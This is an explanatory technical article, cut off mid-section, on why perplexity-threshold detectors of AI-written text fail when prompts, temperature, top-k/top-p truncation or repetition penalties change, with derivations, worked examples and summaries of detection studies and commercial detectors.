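# Why perplexity thresholds for detecting AI-written text fail when prompts or decoding settings change

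## How a perplexity threshold labels a text

Detectors of AI-written text estimate whether a person or a language model wrote a passage. Some rely only on how predictable the text is to a language model, usually measured by perplexity. Perplexity is low when the model gave high probability to most of the words. These detectors label a text machine-written if its perplexity is below a fixed threshold.

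The same language model can write texts with very different perplexities, depending on the prompt (the instructions or opening text a user supplies) and the decoding settings (the rules for picking each next word from the model's probabilities). A threshold that worked on one batch of machine texts can therefore miss the next batch, and raising it to catch those texts mislabels more human writing as machine-written.

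### From tokens to perplexity

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, a model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A program generates text by picking one token using these probabilities, appending it and repeating. A detector scores a finished text by running a model over it and looking up, at each position, the probability of the token that appears there.

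Detection usually involves two models. The generator is the model that wrote the text, and the scoring model is the one inside the detector. All the quantities below are computed with the scoring model.

The surprisal of a token is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, given the tokens before it:

surprisal of token i = −ln p(token i | tokens 1 to i−1)

A certain token has surprisal 0, and the number grows as the probability shrinks. The log-perplexity of a text of L tokens is the average surprisal, and perplexity undoes the logarithm:

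log-perplexity = (surprisal 1 + surprisal 2 + … + surprisal L) / L

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

Take the text "Rain fell all night", treat each word as one token, and suppose that the scoring model gives these (invented) probabilities:

| Token | Probability | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| fell | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| all | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| night | 0.80 | 0.22 |

The surprisals add up to 7.82. Dividing by four gives a log-perplexity of 1.96, and so a perplexity of e^1.96, or about 7.1. This is equivalent to choosing among about seven equally likely tokens at every step. If the text ended in "winter" instead, with a probability of 0.01, the last surprisal would rise to 4.61, the log-perplexity to 3.05 and the perplexity to 21, about three times the original score. In a text of 400 tokens, the same substitution would raise the perplexity by about 1% if the other probabilities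 stayed the same, which is one reason very short texts are hard to judge.

### Why machine text scores low

Human text is usually more surprising to a language model than generated text, even though training lowers the model's log-perplexity on mostly human text. This is largely because of how programs pick tokens. A trained model still spreads some probability over thousands of unlikely words, and people use such words fairly often. Most text generators rarely do, because their decoding settings favour the most likely tokens. In *GLTR*, Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush (2019) based a detection tool on this assumption and tested the assumption on 300 articles, half of them machine-written. With GPT-2 as the scoring model, words outside its 100 most likely predictions were 2.41 times as frequent in the human texts as in the generated ones. People also used unlikely words where the model's entropy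 was low. Entropy is the average surprisal at a position if the next token is drawn from the model's own distribution, so it is low when one or two continuations hold nearly all the probability.

The pattern is weaker but still appears when the scoring model did not write the text. Most of the generated articles in that test came from the largest GPT-2. When Gehrmann and colleagues scored with BERT, a model of a different design, the ratio fell from 2.41 to 1.67. Language models learn from overlapping text with much the same objective, and they tend to rate the same text as likely. The size of the gap depends on the generator's settings, above all on temperature, which sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the program draws a token.

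A detector usually has to score text with a substitute model, because its users don't know which model wrote the text, if any did, and the companies behind the popular chatbots have often withheld the full probabilities. *HowkGPT* (Vasilatos, Alam and colleagues, 2023) scored ChatGPT's homework answers with the much older GPT-2 for this reason, and the answers still had comparatively low perplexity.

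A detector usually lacks the prompt as well. The generator picks each token given the prompt and the text so far, but the detector computes probabilities from the text alone. Gehrmann and colleagues flagged this as a possible limitation in 2019. Their first impression was that the influence of a hidden opening faded quickly, and they asked for a proper study. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) attributes the failure of plain perplexity as a detector to the missing prompt.

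### Setting the threshold

The formula doesn't set a cut-off, so someone has to choose one using a calibration sample, a set of texts whose origin is known. Two rates describe the result. The false-positive rate is the share of human texts that the detector labels machine-written, and the true-positive rate is the share of machine texts that it labels machine-written. The detector misses the rest of the machine texts.

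Suppose the calibration sample contains ten human texts with perplexities of 14, 19, 24, 26, 29, 33, 38, 45, 57 and 80, and ten machine texts with perplexities of 6, 8, 9, 11, 12, 13, 16, 20, 21 and 27. These numbers are invented too. The detector flags every text strictly below the threshold.

| Rule for choosing | Threshold | False-positive rate | True-positive rate | Wrong labels out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
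| No false positives allowed | 14 | 0% | 60% | 4 |
| At most 10% false positives | 19 | 10% | 70% | 4 |
| Fewest wrong labels | 22 | 20% | 90% | 3 |

The methods in the first two rows cap the false-positive rate. They require only human texts, which the developer sorts by perplexity before deciding how many may fall below the threshold and setting it accordingly. This doesn't control how many machine texts the detector will catch. Developers who worry about false accusations prefer this approach. Turnitin, which sells plagiarism and AI checks to schools and universities, aims for a false-positive rate under 1% and tests every new version of its detector on more than 700,000 academic papers that predate ChatGPT. Hans and colleagues set the rate at 0.01%, the lowest they had the computing power to measure reliably. Checking a rate that low takes many human texts, since even 10,000 would produce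 only one false positive on average.

The rule in the last row picks the threshold that best separates human from machine texts, so the sample must contain both. The survey *Automatic Detection of Machine Generated Text* (2020) describes an early version, which labels a text by whether its likelihood is closer to the average for machine texts or for human texts. The threshold depends on how "best" is defined. On one set of student and ChatGPT answers, Vasilatos and colleagues got a threshold of 22.5 when they maximised the F1 score, a common summary of a classifier's hits and errors. They got 19 when they maximised, in effect, the average of the share of human texts labelled correctly and the share of machine texts labelled correctly. A student answer with a perplexity of 21 would be labelled machine-written under the first threshold and human under the second. A threshold chosen this way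 also depends on the machine texts in the sample, including the prompts and settings used to generate them.

Neither kind of threshold transfers between scoring models. The guidance for users of GPTZero, an early commercial detector, used to be that a text with a perplexity above 85 was more likely than not written by a human. That threshold is about four times those derived from the homework data. Models differ in how they split text into tokens and in the probabilities they assign to them, so a threshold is meaningful only for the model that produced the scores.

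### AUROC, a measure without a threshold

To compare detectors before choosing a threshold, researchers usually use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. The area is the probability that a randomly chosen machine text scores as more machine-like than a randomly chosen human text. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. A value below 0.5 means the detector tends to score human texts as more machine-like than machine texts.

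The invented sample has 10 × 10 = 100 pairs of one machine and one human text. The machine text has the lower perplexity in 91 of them, so the AUROC is 0.91. This calculation needs no threshold because it uses only the order of the scores. If a different scoring model doubled all twenty perplexities, the AUROC would still be 0.91, but a detector that kept its threshold of 19 would catch three of the ten machine texts instead of seven.

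Something similar happens with real texts. *MAGE* (2023), a benchmark with ten sources of human writing and 27 generators, includes a detector that uses GLTR's measurements. With one source and one generator at a time, its AUROC was 0.94, and it labelled 91% of human and 84% of machine texts correctly. On the full mixture, the AUROC fell to 0.74, which is poor but well above guessing. The detector still labelled 98% of machine texts correctly, but it wrongly flagged 88% of human texts. Hans and colleagues found that AUROC often bore no relation to the true-positive rate when they held false positives below 1%. A high AUROC shows that some good threshold exists for the texts in the test, but it doesn't show that the detector's actual threshold is close to it, and a student under suspicion is judged by the actual threshold.

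### From GLTR to the detectors of 2026

GLTR, released in 2019, coloured each word by its rank in the scoring model's predictions, with green for the top ten and purple for anything beyond the top thousand, and left readers to judge whether the text was generated. With its help, 35 students improved from 54% to 72% accuracy at telling real texts from generated ones. In the same year OpenAI tried a zero-shot detector, which uses a language model's probabilities without training on labelled examples. It applied an automatic threshold to the total probability of a text. OpenAI's report on GPT-2, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), gives its accuracy as 83% to 85% on texts sampled only from the generator's 40 most likely tokens at each step. A simple trained classifier that counted words and word pairs reached 93% or more on the same kind of text. Perplexity-based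 detection still spread to classrooms. GPTZero launched in January 2023 with a method based on perplexity and "burstiness", the variation of perplexity within a document, and had half a million users within a week, according to its founder Tian in *Perplexity, burstiness, and statistical AI detection*. Many other companies followed, according to *Detecting LLM-Generated Text in Computing Education* (2023). Turnitin's detector processed 38 million submissions in its first six weeks, as THE Journal reported in *Turnitin AI Detector Analyzed 38M Submissions in its First 6 Weeks* (2023).

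The best-known commercial detectors have since moved away from perplexity or never used it. GPTZero replaced perplexity and burstiness with a deep-learning model in autumn 2023, according to its help page *How do I interpret burstiness or perplexity?*, updated in July 2026. Its technical report, *GPTZero* (Adam, Cui and colleagues, 2026), describes a network trained on labelled human and machine texts. Epoch AI, a research group that tested three detectors in 2026, still wrote that GPTZero relies on perplexity and burstiness, but the company's account of its own product is better evidence. Originality.ai also describes its detector as a trained model, in *How Does AI Content Detection Work?*, as does Pangram. Pangram's main complaint about perplexity is that it labels famous human texts such as the Declaration of Independence as machine-written, because they appear so often in language models'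 training data. Pangram sells a rival method and so has a reason to stress this flaw, but the flaw follows directly from the perplexity formula.

Turnitin says that its model is "not explicitly programmed" to evaluate perplexity, but also that its classifiers learn to detect differences in word probability between human and machine writing. Predictability may well still affect the result, though not as a separate value that anyone can inspect. The model still applies a threshold, giving each sentence a score between 0 and 1 and labeling those above a set value as AI.

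Scores built directly on a model's probabilities are still used mainly in open-source zero-shot detectors, which need no labelled training data and, in some cases, only modest hardware. In *The Perplexity Trap*, Banerjee (2026) tested three of these detectors on 500 granted European telecom patents and 500 machine-written counterparts. The intended use was patent work, where the available computer may have a consumer graphics card with 8 GB of memory. European patent law requires claims to be clear and concise, which pushes human drafters towards text with the same low perplexity that the detectors treat as a sign of machine writing.

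## How temperature and other decoding settings change perplexity

Before the program that generates a text draws a token, it usually reshapes the generator's probabilities. The decoding settings determine how.

### The settings

Temperature is a number T. The program raises every probability to the power 1/T, then divides by the total so that the results add up to 1 again:

q(token) = p(token)^(1/T) / (sum of p^(1/T) over the whole vocabulary)

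At T = 1 the probabilities don't change. At T = 0.5 the program squares each probability, which widens the gap between likely and unlikely tokens, and at T = 2 it takes square roots, which narrows the gap. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) states that as T approaches 0, the most likely token gets all the probability, and as T grows without bound, every token becomes equally likely. Always picking the most likely token is called greedy decoding.

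Other settings cut off the unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. The 2019 OpenAI test on GPT-2 text used top-k sampling with k = 40. Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen share, such as 0.9. The size of this group varies by position, and may be one token after "the United States of" and hundreds at the start of a sentence.

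A repetition penalty makes tokens that have already appeared less likely. It changes the model's raw scores before the program turns them into probabilities. The widely used Hugging Face software divides positive scores by the penalty and multiplies negative ones by it. A penalty of 1.05 lowers a raw score of 20 to 19.05, which cuts the token's odds against unused tokens by a factor of 2.6. A penalty of 1.3 cuts them by a factor of about 100. After a few hundred tokens, the penalty also applies to "the", "of" and the comma, even where grammar allows almost nothing else.

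### Why surprisal rises with temperature

A detector doesn't know the temperature, so it scores the text with unmodified probabilities. Assume for now that the scoring model is also the generator, and hold the text so far (the prefix) fixed. The program draws the next token from q, and the detector charges it a surprisal of −ln p. The expected surprisal is then

S(T) = −(sum over tokens of q × ln p)

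We can see how S changes with T by setting b = 1/T. Then q = p^b / Z, where Z is the total of the p^b values, and S = −m, where m is the average of ln p under q.

1. The derivative of ln Z with respect to b is m. The derivative of ln q is therefore ln p − m, meaning that raising b shifts probability towards tokens with an above-average ln p.
2. The derivative of m is then the sum of q × (ln p − m) × ln p, which is the variance of ln p under q.
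3. Since S = −m, its derivative with respect to b is minus that variance. The derivative of b with respect to T is −1/T². Multiplying the two gives

dS/dT = Var(ln p) / T²

with the variance taken under the tempered distribution q. A variance can't be negative, so at a fixed prefix the expected surprisal never falls as the temperature rises. It stays level only if all the possible tokens are equally likely.

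Take a vocabulary of three tokens with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Their surprisals are 0.51, 1.20 and 2.30.

| Setting | Probabilities used for the draw | Expected surprisal | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1, 0, 0 | 0.51 | 1.67 |
| T = 0.5 | 0.78, 0.20, 0.02 | 0.69 | 1.98 |
| T = 1 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.90 | 2.45 |
| T = 2 | 0.47, 0.33, 0.19 | 1.09 | 2.97 |
| T without limit | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.34 | 3.82 |

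At T = 1 the variance of ln p is 0.315, so the formula predicts that raising T to 1.1 adds about 0.03 to the expected surprisal, and the exact calculation agrees. The perplexity in the last row exceeds 3, the number of tokens available, because the detector still assigns most of the probability to the first token, while the sampled token is often one of the other two.

Top-k and top-p sampling can only lower the expected surprisal at a given position, because they remove the tokens with the highest surprisals. With k = 2, or with top-p at 0.8, the program draws the first token two-thirds of the time and the second token one-third of the time. The expected surprisal is then 0.74 and the perplexity is 2.10.

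When a different model scores the text, the same steps give a covariance instead of the variance. Expected surprisal then changes with temperature at the rate Cov(ln p, ln s) / T², where s is the scoring model's probability for each token. Expected surprisal still rises with temperature as long as the two models tend to favour the same tokens, which they usually do.

An example with only three tokens understates the effect of temperature. A real vocabulary can hold more than 100,000 tokens, and nearly all of them form a long tail of implausible choices at any given position. Suppose one token has a probability of 0.99 and 100,000 others share the remaining 0.01 equally.

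| Temperature | Chance of drawing a tail token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2% | 1.04 |
| 1.0 | 1% | 1.19 |
| 1.1 | 4% | 1.98 |
| 1.2 | 13% | 8.1 |
| 1.3 | 29% | 114 |

At T = 1.3, each tail token is about 29 times as likely as at T = 1. Its probability is still only about three in a million, but there are 100,000 such tokens, so together they hold almost a third of the total probability. Below T = 1, the tail's share shrinks to almost nothing. Perplexity therefore changes much more when temperature rises above 1 than when it falls below 1, unless top-k or top-p sampling has removed the tail.

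### How the effect compounds over a text

The derivation holds the prefix fixed, but in generated text each sampled token becomes part of the prefix for the next one. An odd token makes the context unusual, which flattens the model's probabilities and makes further odd tokens more likely.

In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) measured this drift in base models (models not trained to follow instructions) with up to 72 billion parameters. The models continued Wikipedia passages, stories and programs for up to 1,024 tokens at T = 1. Entropy per token kept climbing in the models' own text, while average surprisal on human text stayed level or fell slightly from beginning to end. Larger models hardly helped with prose, where reducing the error tenfold would take about ten billion times as much training data at the paper's fitted rate. Code improved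 faster.

The same paper defines a model as calibrated if the entropy of its own text equals its average surprisal on human text. If such a model were sampled at T = 1 and scored with the same prompts, its text would be as predictable as human text on average, and a perplexity threshold could not separate the two. On this view, machine text scores low because decoding settings or later training push its perplexity below the human level. Without such settings, the perplexity of text from real base models drifts above that level. Lowering the temperature corrects the drift, and the temperature at which entropy and human surprisal match is similar for small and large models.

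Perplexity can also drift downwards. At low temperatures a model tends to repeat itself, and a passage that copies an earlier one is almost entirely predictable. *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida, 2025) includes a sample in which a model running at T = 0.5 wrote a research abstract, reproduced the prompt and then wrote the same abstract again.

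In contrast to the climbing entropy, *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) found that the branching factor usually shrank as the text went on, in both base and chat models. The branching factor is e raised to the average entropy, and can be read as the effective number of next tokens. The two studies probably disagree because they used different decoding settings. Yang and colleagues sampled mostly with top-p at 0.9, which excludes the rare tokens that start the drift, whereas Cao and colleagues sampled from the full distribution. An experiment by Yang and colleagues supports this explanation. When they replaced the start of a text with random tokens, the branching factor jumped, then fell again as the model continued. This suggests that a model can recover from a single run of unlikely tokens, but that sampling at a high temperature without truncation keeps adding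 more of them.

### Perplexity measured across 37 settings

Dubois and colleagues made the most complete measurements. They took 2,000 human-written English texts and their prompts from RAID, a benchmark for detectors that covers 11 kinds of writing. They then used Llama-3.2-3B, a base model with about three billion parameters, to generate a response of up to 512 tokens to every prompt under each of 37 decoding configurations. They removed the prompts before analysis and scored the texts with the same Llama model, which is a favourable case for a detector.

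| Text | Mean perplexity | Compared with human text |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 14.32 | 1 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 2.64 | 0.18 |
| Temperature 0.7 | 4.10 | 0.29 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 11.07 | 0.77 |
| Temperature 1.0 | 38.08 | 2.7 |
| Temperature 1.1 | 612 | 43 |
| Temperature 1.2 | 7,049 | 492 |
| Top-k 10 | 4.98 | 0.35 |
| Top-k 100 | 11.12 | 0.78 |
| Top-k 1,000 | 73.69 | 5.1 |
| Top-p 0.5 | 2.71 | 0.19 |
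| Top-p 0.9 | 10.41 | 0.73 |
| Top-p 0.95 | 19.07 | 1.3 |
| Repetition penalty 1.05 | 107.55 | 7.5 |
| Repetition penalty 1.30 | 737 | 51 |

Between T = 0.5 and T = 1.0 the mean perplexity rises by a factor of 14, and somewhere between 0.9 and 1.0 it passes the human average. Above 1 it explodes, much as the long-tail example predicts. A repetition penalty of 1.05, about the smallest anyone would bother to set, is enough to make machine text several times as surprising as human text. (The paper's formula for this penalty would actually make repeated tokens more likely. But the texts came from Hugging Face's software, which applies it the right way round.)

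The individual averages are somewhat suspect because perplexity is an exponential, so a few extreme texts can dominate a mean. Typical sampling, which keeps the tokens whose surprisal is closest to the entropy, gave 6.49 at a setting of 0.80, 306.77 at 0.90 and 19.70 at 0.95. With 2,000 texts, a single one with a perplexity of about 590,000 would account for the excess at 0.90, and so would some 40 texts as garbled as the average output at T = 1.3. Top-k sampling gave 16.04 at k = 50, well above the results at 20 and 75, and one text with a perplexity of 16,000 would explain the difference. Top-k 1,000 also came out higher than T = 1.0 with no truncation, even though cutting off the tail lowers the expected surprisal at each position. The figure of 38.08 may therefore be well off in either direction. Averaging log-perplexities or reporting medians would have given more stable numbers.

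In the same dataset, Simpson's index also puts the crossing point between T = 0.9 and T = 1.0. The index is the chance that two tokens picked at random from a text are the same. It was 0.66% for the human texts, 0.73% at T = 0.9, 0.57% at T = 1.0 and 0.22% at T = 1.1. It can't exceed 1, so a few extreme texts have little influence on it.

The perplexities for temperatures above T = 1 matter less in practice than their size suggests, because nobody would hand in the text. The published sample at T = 1.2 opens with a passable sentence about image segmentation but soon turns into code fragments, stray brackets and strings such as "coronerg booster upbringing". The sample with a repetition penalty of 1.05 reads like a clumsy abstract with invented words like "constraintigraph", but a hurried reader could accept it. For usable text from this model, changing the temperature moves perplexity between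 roughly 3 and 38, and a light repetition penalty can take it beyond that range.

These results all come from one small base model writing English. Most machine text that teachers and editors see comes from much larger models further trained as chat assistants.

### Does temperature still matter for chat models?

Alignment or instruction tuning, the training that turns a base model into an assistant, concentrates the model's probabilities on fewer tokens. Yang and colleagues found that it cut the branching factor by a factor of two to five overall, and sometimes from 12 to 1.2 at the start of an answer. Cao and colleagues also found lower entropy after instruction tuning. In the largest instruction-tuned models they tested, entropy fell below the average surprisal of human text, so text from those models should be more predictable than human writing even at T = 1. Changing the temperature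 also has less effect on these models because they have fewer plausible tokens to choose from.

The size of the reduction is harder to establish. Yang and colleagues measured several models' accuracy on multiple-choice science questions at T = 0.6 with top-p 0.9 and at T = 1.0 with no truncation.

| Model | Cautious settings | T = 1.0, no truncation | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B, base | 78.0% | 63.5% | 19% |
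| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 78.5% | 75.9% | 3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 54.0% | 37.0% | 31% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.0% | 50.5% | 20% |

They report that accuracy typically changes by less than 10% for chat models, but that summary doesn't fit the smaller Instruct model. Accuracy is also a poor proxy for perplexity, because a model can word its reasoning in many ways and still choose the same multiple-choice answer.

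Two other studies support this, though neither measured perplexity. *p-less Sampling* (2025) reports that at temperatures from 0.5 to 1.0, several truncation rules left about one candidate token per step. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) drew ten answers to each of 200 questions from Qwen3-14B-Instruct and grouped them by shared wording. Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.7 reduced the average number of groups per question from 3.58 to 2.96, even though the answers were already rather uniform at 1.0.

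The most direct evidence is older and suggests that temperature has a large effect. In *Detecting Machine-Generated Long-Form Content with Latent-Space Variables*, Tian, Pan and Peng (2024) had Llama 3 and GPT-4 write film synopses, news and introductions to academic papers at two temperatures, then scored the texts with GPT-Neo, a smaller and older model. On the synopses, perplexity separated machine from human text with an AUROC of 0.98 at T = 0.7 but 0.54, barely above guessing, at T = 1.0. On the academic introductions, the AUROC fell only from 0.98 to 0.90. The temperature change was modest, and chat models stay fluent at both settings.

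Low entropy doesn't guarantee a small effect. According to the derivation, sensitivity depends on the variance of ln p. At T = 1, this variance is larger for a position where one token holds 98% of the probability and two others hold 1% each (0.41) than for the three-token example (0.32). Temperature stops mattering only when the leading token is even more dominant. The effect is probably weaker in the chat models of 2026 than in Llama-3.2-3B, but the size of the reduction is unknown and probably varies with the kind of text.

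### Which settings users can still change

Changes to decoding settings are a smaller problem for the newest commercial models, because the companies have been removing the controls. Programmers used to set temperature and top-p freely, but when Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025, Anthropic began to require that they choose one or the other. Anthropic's *Migration guide* states that Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 5 reject any request with a non-default temperature, top-p or top-k. For Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, AWS's *Claude Fable 5* page allows only a temperature of exactly 1.0 and a top-p of at least 0.99, which leaves almost no room to adjust either. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells programmers to leave out all three settings. They instead set an effort level, which controls how deeply the model thinks before it answers.

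OpenAI has moved in the same direction, but less uniformly. A compatibility table in *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, on its developer forum, shows that reasoning models generally accept no sampling parameters, but that GPT-5.2 accepts temperature and top-p when its reasoning effort is "none". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists effort levels from low to max, without "none", and EvoLink, a vendor, reports that the model rejects temperature and top-p, which is consistent with the forum table. OpenAI's *Model guidance* rules out "none" for GPT-6.1 Sol too. The cheaper GPT-6.1 Terra, which OpenAI recommends for tasks including drafting and revising text, still supports "none" and so may still accept a temperature. According to a 2026 forum post, *New Responses reasoning.content, reasoning.mode, prompt_cache_options not documented by rejecting models*, some models also accept frequency and presence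 penalties when effort is "none". These discourage repetition much as a repetition penalty does.

Fixing a decoding setting removes one source of variation among a single model's texts. But a detector's developer can't infer the model's range of perplexities from that alone, and a company can change its defaults between versions. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can still use every setting that Dubois and colleagues tested, including the repetition penalty.

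## How the prompt changes perplexity

Even with fixed decoding settings, the prompt affects perplexity in two ways. It determines the subject, genre and style of the text, and some kinds of text are more predictable than others. It also makes particular words more likely, which a detector can't account for if it scores the text without the prompt.

The detector's score can be split into two parts:

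log-perplexity without the prompt = log-perplexity with the prompt + prompt gap

When a detector scores a text without its prompt, the text's log-perplexity is the sum of two parts. The first is the log-perplexity the text would have if the scoring model were also given the prompt. It is close to zero if the prompt has only one sensible answer and larger if the prompt leaves many choices open. The second part, the prompt gap, is the extra log-perplexity that comes from leaving the prompt out. An unusual subject or style can raise both.

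### Deriving the prompt gap

Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens, each given the prompt and the text so far, gives p(text | prompt), the probability of the whole text given the prompt. Without the prompt, the same multiplication gives p(text). With the scoring model supplying both sets of probabilities, a text of L tokens has two log-perplexities:

with the prompt: −ln p(text | prompt) / L

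without the prompt: −ln p(text) / L

Subtracting the first from the second gives

prompt gap = (ln p(text | prompt) − ln p(text)) / L

Leaving out the prompt multiplies the perplexity by e^(prompt gap). The logarithm of a product is a sum, so we can also calculate the gap token by token. Suppose someone asks for a sentence about a capybara who studies the sky, and the answer is "The capybara studied stars". In this example, the probabilities are invented and each word is one token.

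| Token | Probability with the prompt | Probability without it | Extra surprisal without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.69 |
| capybara | 0.50 | 0.00002 | 10.13 |
| studied | 0.05 | 0.01 | 1.61 |
| stars | 0.20 | 0.04 | 1.61 |

Removing the prompt adds 14.04 to the total surprisal, or 3.51 per token, which raises the perplexity from 5.6 to 188. One word accounts for most of the increase.

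The gap is usually positive for machine text. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood*, derive the expected change in a token's log-probability when a model regains earlier context that it had lost. In their case the lost context is the earlier part of the text, but the algebra is the same for a prompt. If the program draws the next token from the probabilities with the prompt, the expected gain at that position is

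sum over tokens of p(token | prompt, prefix) × ln [p(token | prompt, prefix) / p(token | prefix)]

The expected gain is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. It can't be negative, and it is zero only if the prompt doesn't change the probabilities. The gain can still be negative for individual tokens. This result assumes that the scoring model is the generator and that the decoding settings don't change its probabilities. With a different scoring model, the expected gain could be negative, although it will usually be positive if the two models respond to a prompt in similar ways.

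### Why the gap shrinks in long texts

Once the word "capybara" has appeared, the detector's scoring model can use it to predict the rest of the text, so knowing the prompt helps little. Suppose the example continues and the prompt lowers the surprisal of each later token by only 0.02. At 40 tokens, the average gap is 0.37 per token, so leaving out the prompt raises the perplexity by 45%. At 400 tokens, the gap is 0.055 and the increase is 6%.

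There is also a general limit. The probability of a text is the total over all the prompts that could have led to it, so it is at least as large as the contribution of the actual prompt:

p(text) ≥ p(prompt) × p(text | prompt)

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

ln p(text | prompt) − ln p(text) ≤ −ln p(prompt)

The right-hand side is the total surprisal of the prompt, which doesn't depend on the length of the text. If a one-sentence prompt has a total surprisal of 50, the gap can't exceed 0.5 per token in a text of 100 tokens, or 0.05 in a text of 1,000. The limit is approximate because a real scoring model doesn't compute p(text) by summing over prompts.

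The limit is of little use when the prompt is long. A news article pasted in for summarising may have a total surprisal of more than 1,000, while the summary may be only 100 tokens long. The prompt can keep lowering surprisal to the end of the summary, because each new name or figure comes from the article.

### Counting and the capybara

Hans and colleagues illustrate the problem with two prompts. The first is "1, 2, 3," which a model may continue with "4, 5, 6". This continuation has very low perplexity whoever writes it. Hiding the prompt from a detector hardly changes this, since only the "4" is hard to predict without it.

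The second prompt asks for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist, and GPT-4 wrote about "Dr. Capy Cosmos". The passage scored 2.20 under Falcon, an open-weight model, well above the average for both human and machine text. The paper calls this number a perplexity, but it is evidently a log-perplexity, because a perplexity of 2.20 would be far too low for a whimsical story. The perplexity is therefore e^2.20, or about 9.0. A detector that relied on perplexity alone would label the passage human, but the normalised score that Hans and colleagues propose correctly labels it as machine text.

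The paper doesn't report a score with the prompt included, but a rough calculation suggests that the missing prompt explains only part of the result. The passage has 103 words, or about 125 tokens, and its total surprisal is about 275. The prompt has 13 words, most of them ordinary, so its surprisal is perhaps 50. By the limit above, leaving it out added at most about 0.4 per token. With the prompt included, the log-perplexity would be about 1.8 or more, and the perplexity at least 6. The rest of the surprisal comes from the kind of text the prompt asked for, which includes an invented name and stars that whisper secrets.

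### Experiments that put the prompt back

An early experiment seemed to show that the missing prompt explained nearly all of the failures. In *The Impact of Prompts on Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Text*, Taguchi, Gu and Sakurai (2024) took 200 human texts from XSum, a dataset of news articles. They had Llama 2 7B Chat write summaries of up to 200 tokens, then scored both sets of texts with GPT-2 XL. When they scored the texts alone, average log-likelihood (log-perplexity with the sign reversed) had an AUROC of 0.474, slightly worse than guessing. When they placed the prompt before each machine text but left its tokens out of the average, the AUROC rose to 0.998. The AUROC of each of the nine other detectors they tested also rose by at least 0.12.

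The second figure comes from an unfair comparison, because the machine texts were scored with their prompts and the human texts without any. Each prompt contained the article to be summarised, and putting an article before its summary makes the summary more predictable, even if a person wrote it. Part of the rise to 0.998 may therefore reflect the extra context rather than machine authorship. A detector couldn't use this procedure either, since it would need to know which texts were machine-written to decide which ones to score with a prompt. A fairer test would use human and machine summaries of the same articles and place the article before both.

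The figure of 0.474 doesn't have this flaw, because neither group had a prompt. Perplexity alone couldn't separate these summaries from the human texts, but it's unclear from this figure how much of the failure came from the missing articles and how much from comparing summaries with a different kind of writing.

In *Once a Response, Always a Response*, Bao, Ren and colleagues (2026) placed the same generic opening before human and machine texts. The opening describes the model as an AI assistant and the text below as its answer to a user's request. Using four small base models, they measured the resulting change in log-probability per token on 1,000 pairs of texts from each of two test sets. Machine texts gained between 0.026 and 0.049 per token. For human texts, the change ranged from a loss of 0.048 to a gain of 0.021.

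These effects are small. A gain of 0.049 lowers perplexity by about 5%. But in every case the machine texts gained more than the human texts, by 0.028 to 0.080 per token, so the difference Taguchi and colleagues found is probably not just a product of their design. Because the generic opening contains nothing about the subject of the text, it captures only the part of the gap that comes from the text being an assistant's answer. The actual prompt would usually have a larger effect. These results don't show whether a detector can make use of a generic or reconstructed prompt.

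### The same model on two tasks

The task can change perplexity even without random sampling. For each of 500 arXiv papers, Tarım and Onan (2025), in *Can You Detect the Difference?*, had two models each rephrase the abstract and write a new one from the title alone. The models were LLaMA 7B, which writes from left to right, and LLaDA, an eight-billion-parameter diffusion model that starts from a row of blanks and fills them in over many passes. Both ran at a temperature of zero and wrote at most 128 tokens. GPT-2 scored the perplexity throughout.

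| Text | Mean perplexity, rephrasing | Mean perplexity, writing from the title |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 18.37 | 25.27 |
| LLaDA | 44.62 | 17.26 |
| Human abstracts (same texts in both columns) | 43.03 | 43.03 |

Switching from rephrasing abstracts to writing them from the title raised LLaMA's perplexity by 38% but cut LLaDA's by 61%. LLaDA's rephrased abstracts had slightly higher perplexity, on average, than the human ones.

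The overlap in wording suggests why. On BLEU, a measure of shared phrases that runs from 0 to 1, LLaDA's rephrased versions scored 0.249 against the original abstracts, and LLaMA's scored 0.039. LLaDA kept much more of the human wording, and with it the human level of surprisal. Copied phrases are easy to predict for a model that has the original abstract in its prompt, but a detector without the abstract scores them much as it would score the original. Because the prompt is about as long as the answer, this gap in predictability needn't shrink as the text goes on. When LLaDA had only a title and no abstract to copy, its text became much more predictable.

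The paper concludes that diffusion models produce text with human-like perplexity, but its figures support this only for rephrasing. The abstracts that LLaDA wrote from titles have a perplexity of 17.26, the lowest in the table. The comparison with human text is also imperfect, because the limit of 128 tokens probably cut many machine abstracts short. Early tokens tend to have higher surprisal because they have less context, so the shortened abstracts would have slightly higher perplexity than full-length ones.

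### Asking for an outline, a style or a vocabulary

Prompting a model to follow ordinary writing advice can also raise the perplexity of its text. Tian and colleagues tested texts that models wrote in stages, all at a temperature of 1.0. For one version, the model drafted an outline and then expanded it. For the other, it also looked for illogical or vague passages and revised them.

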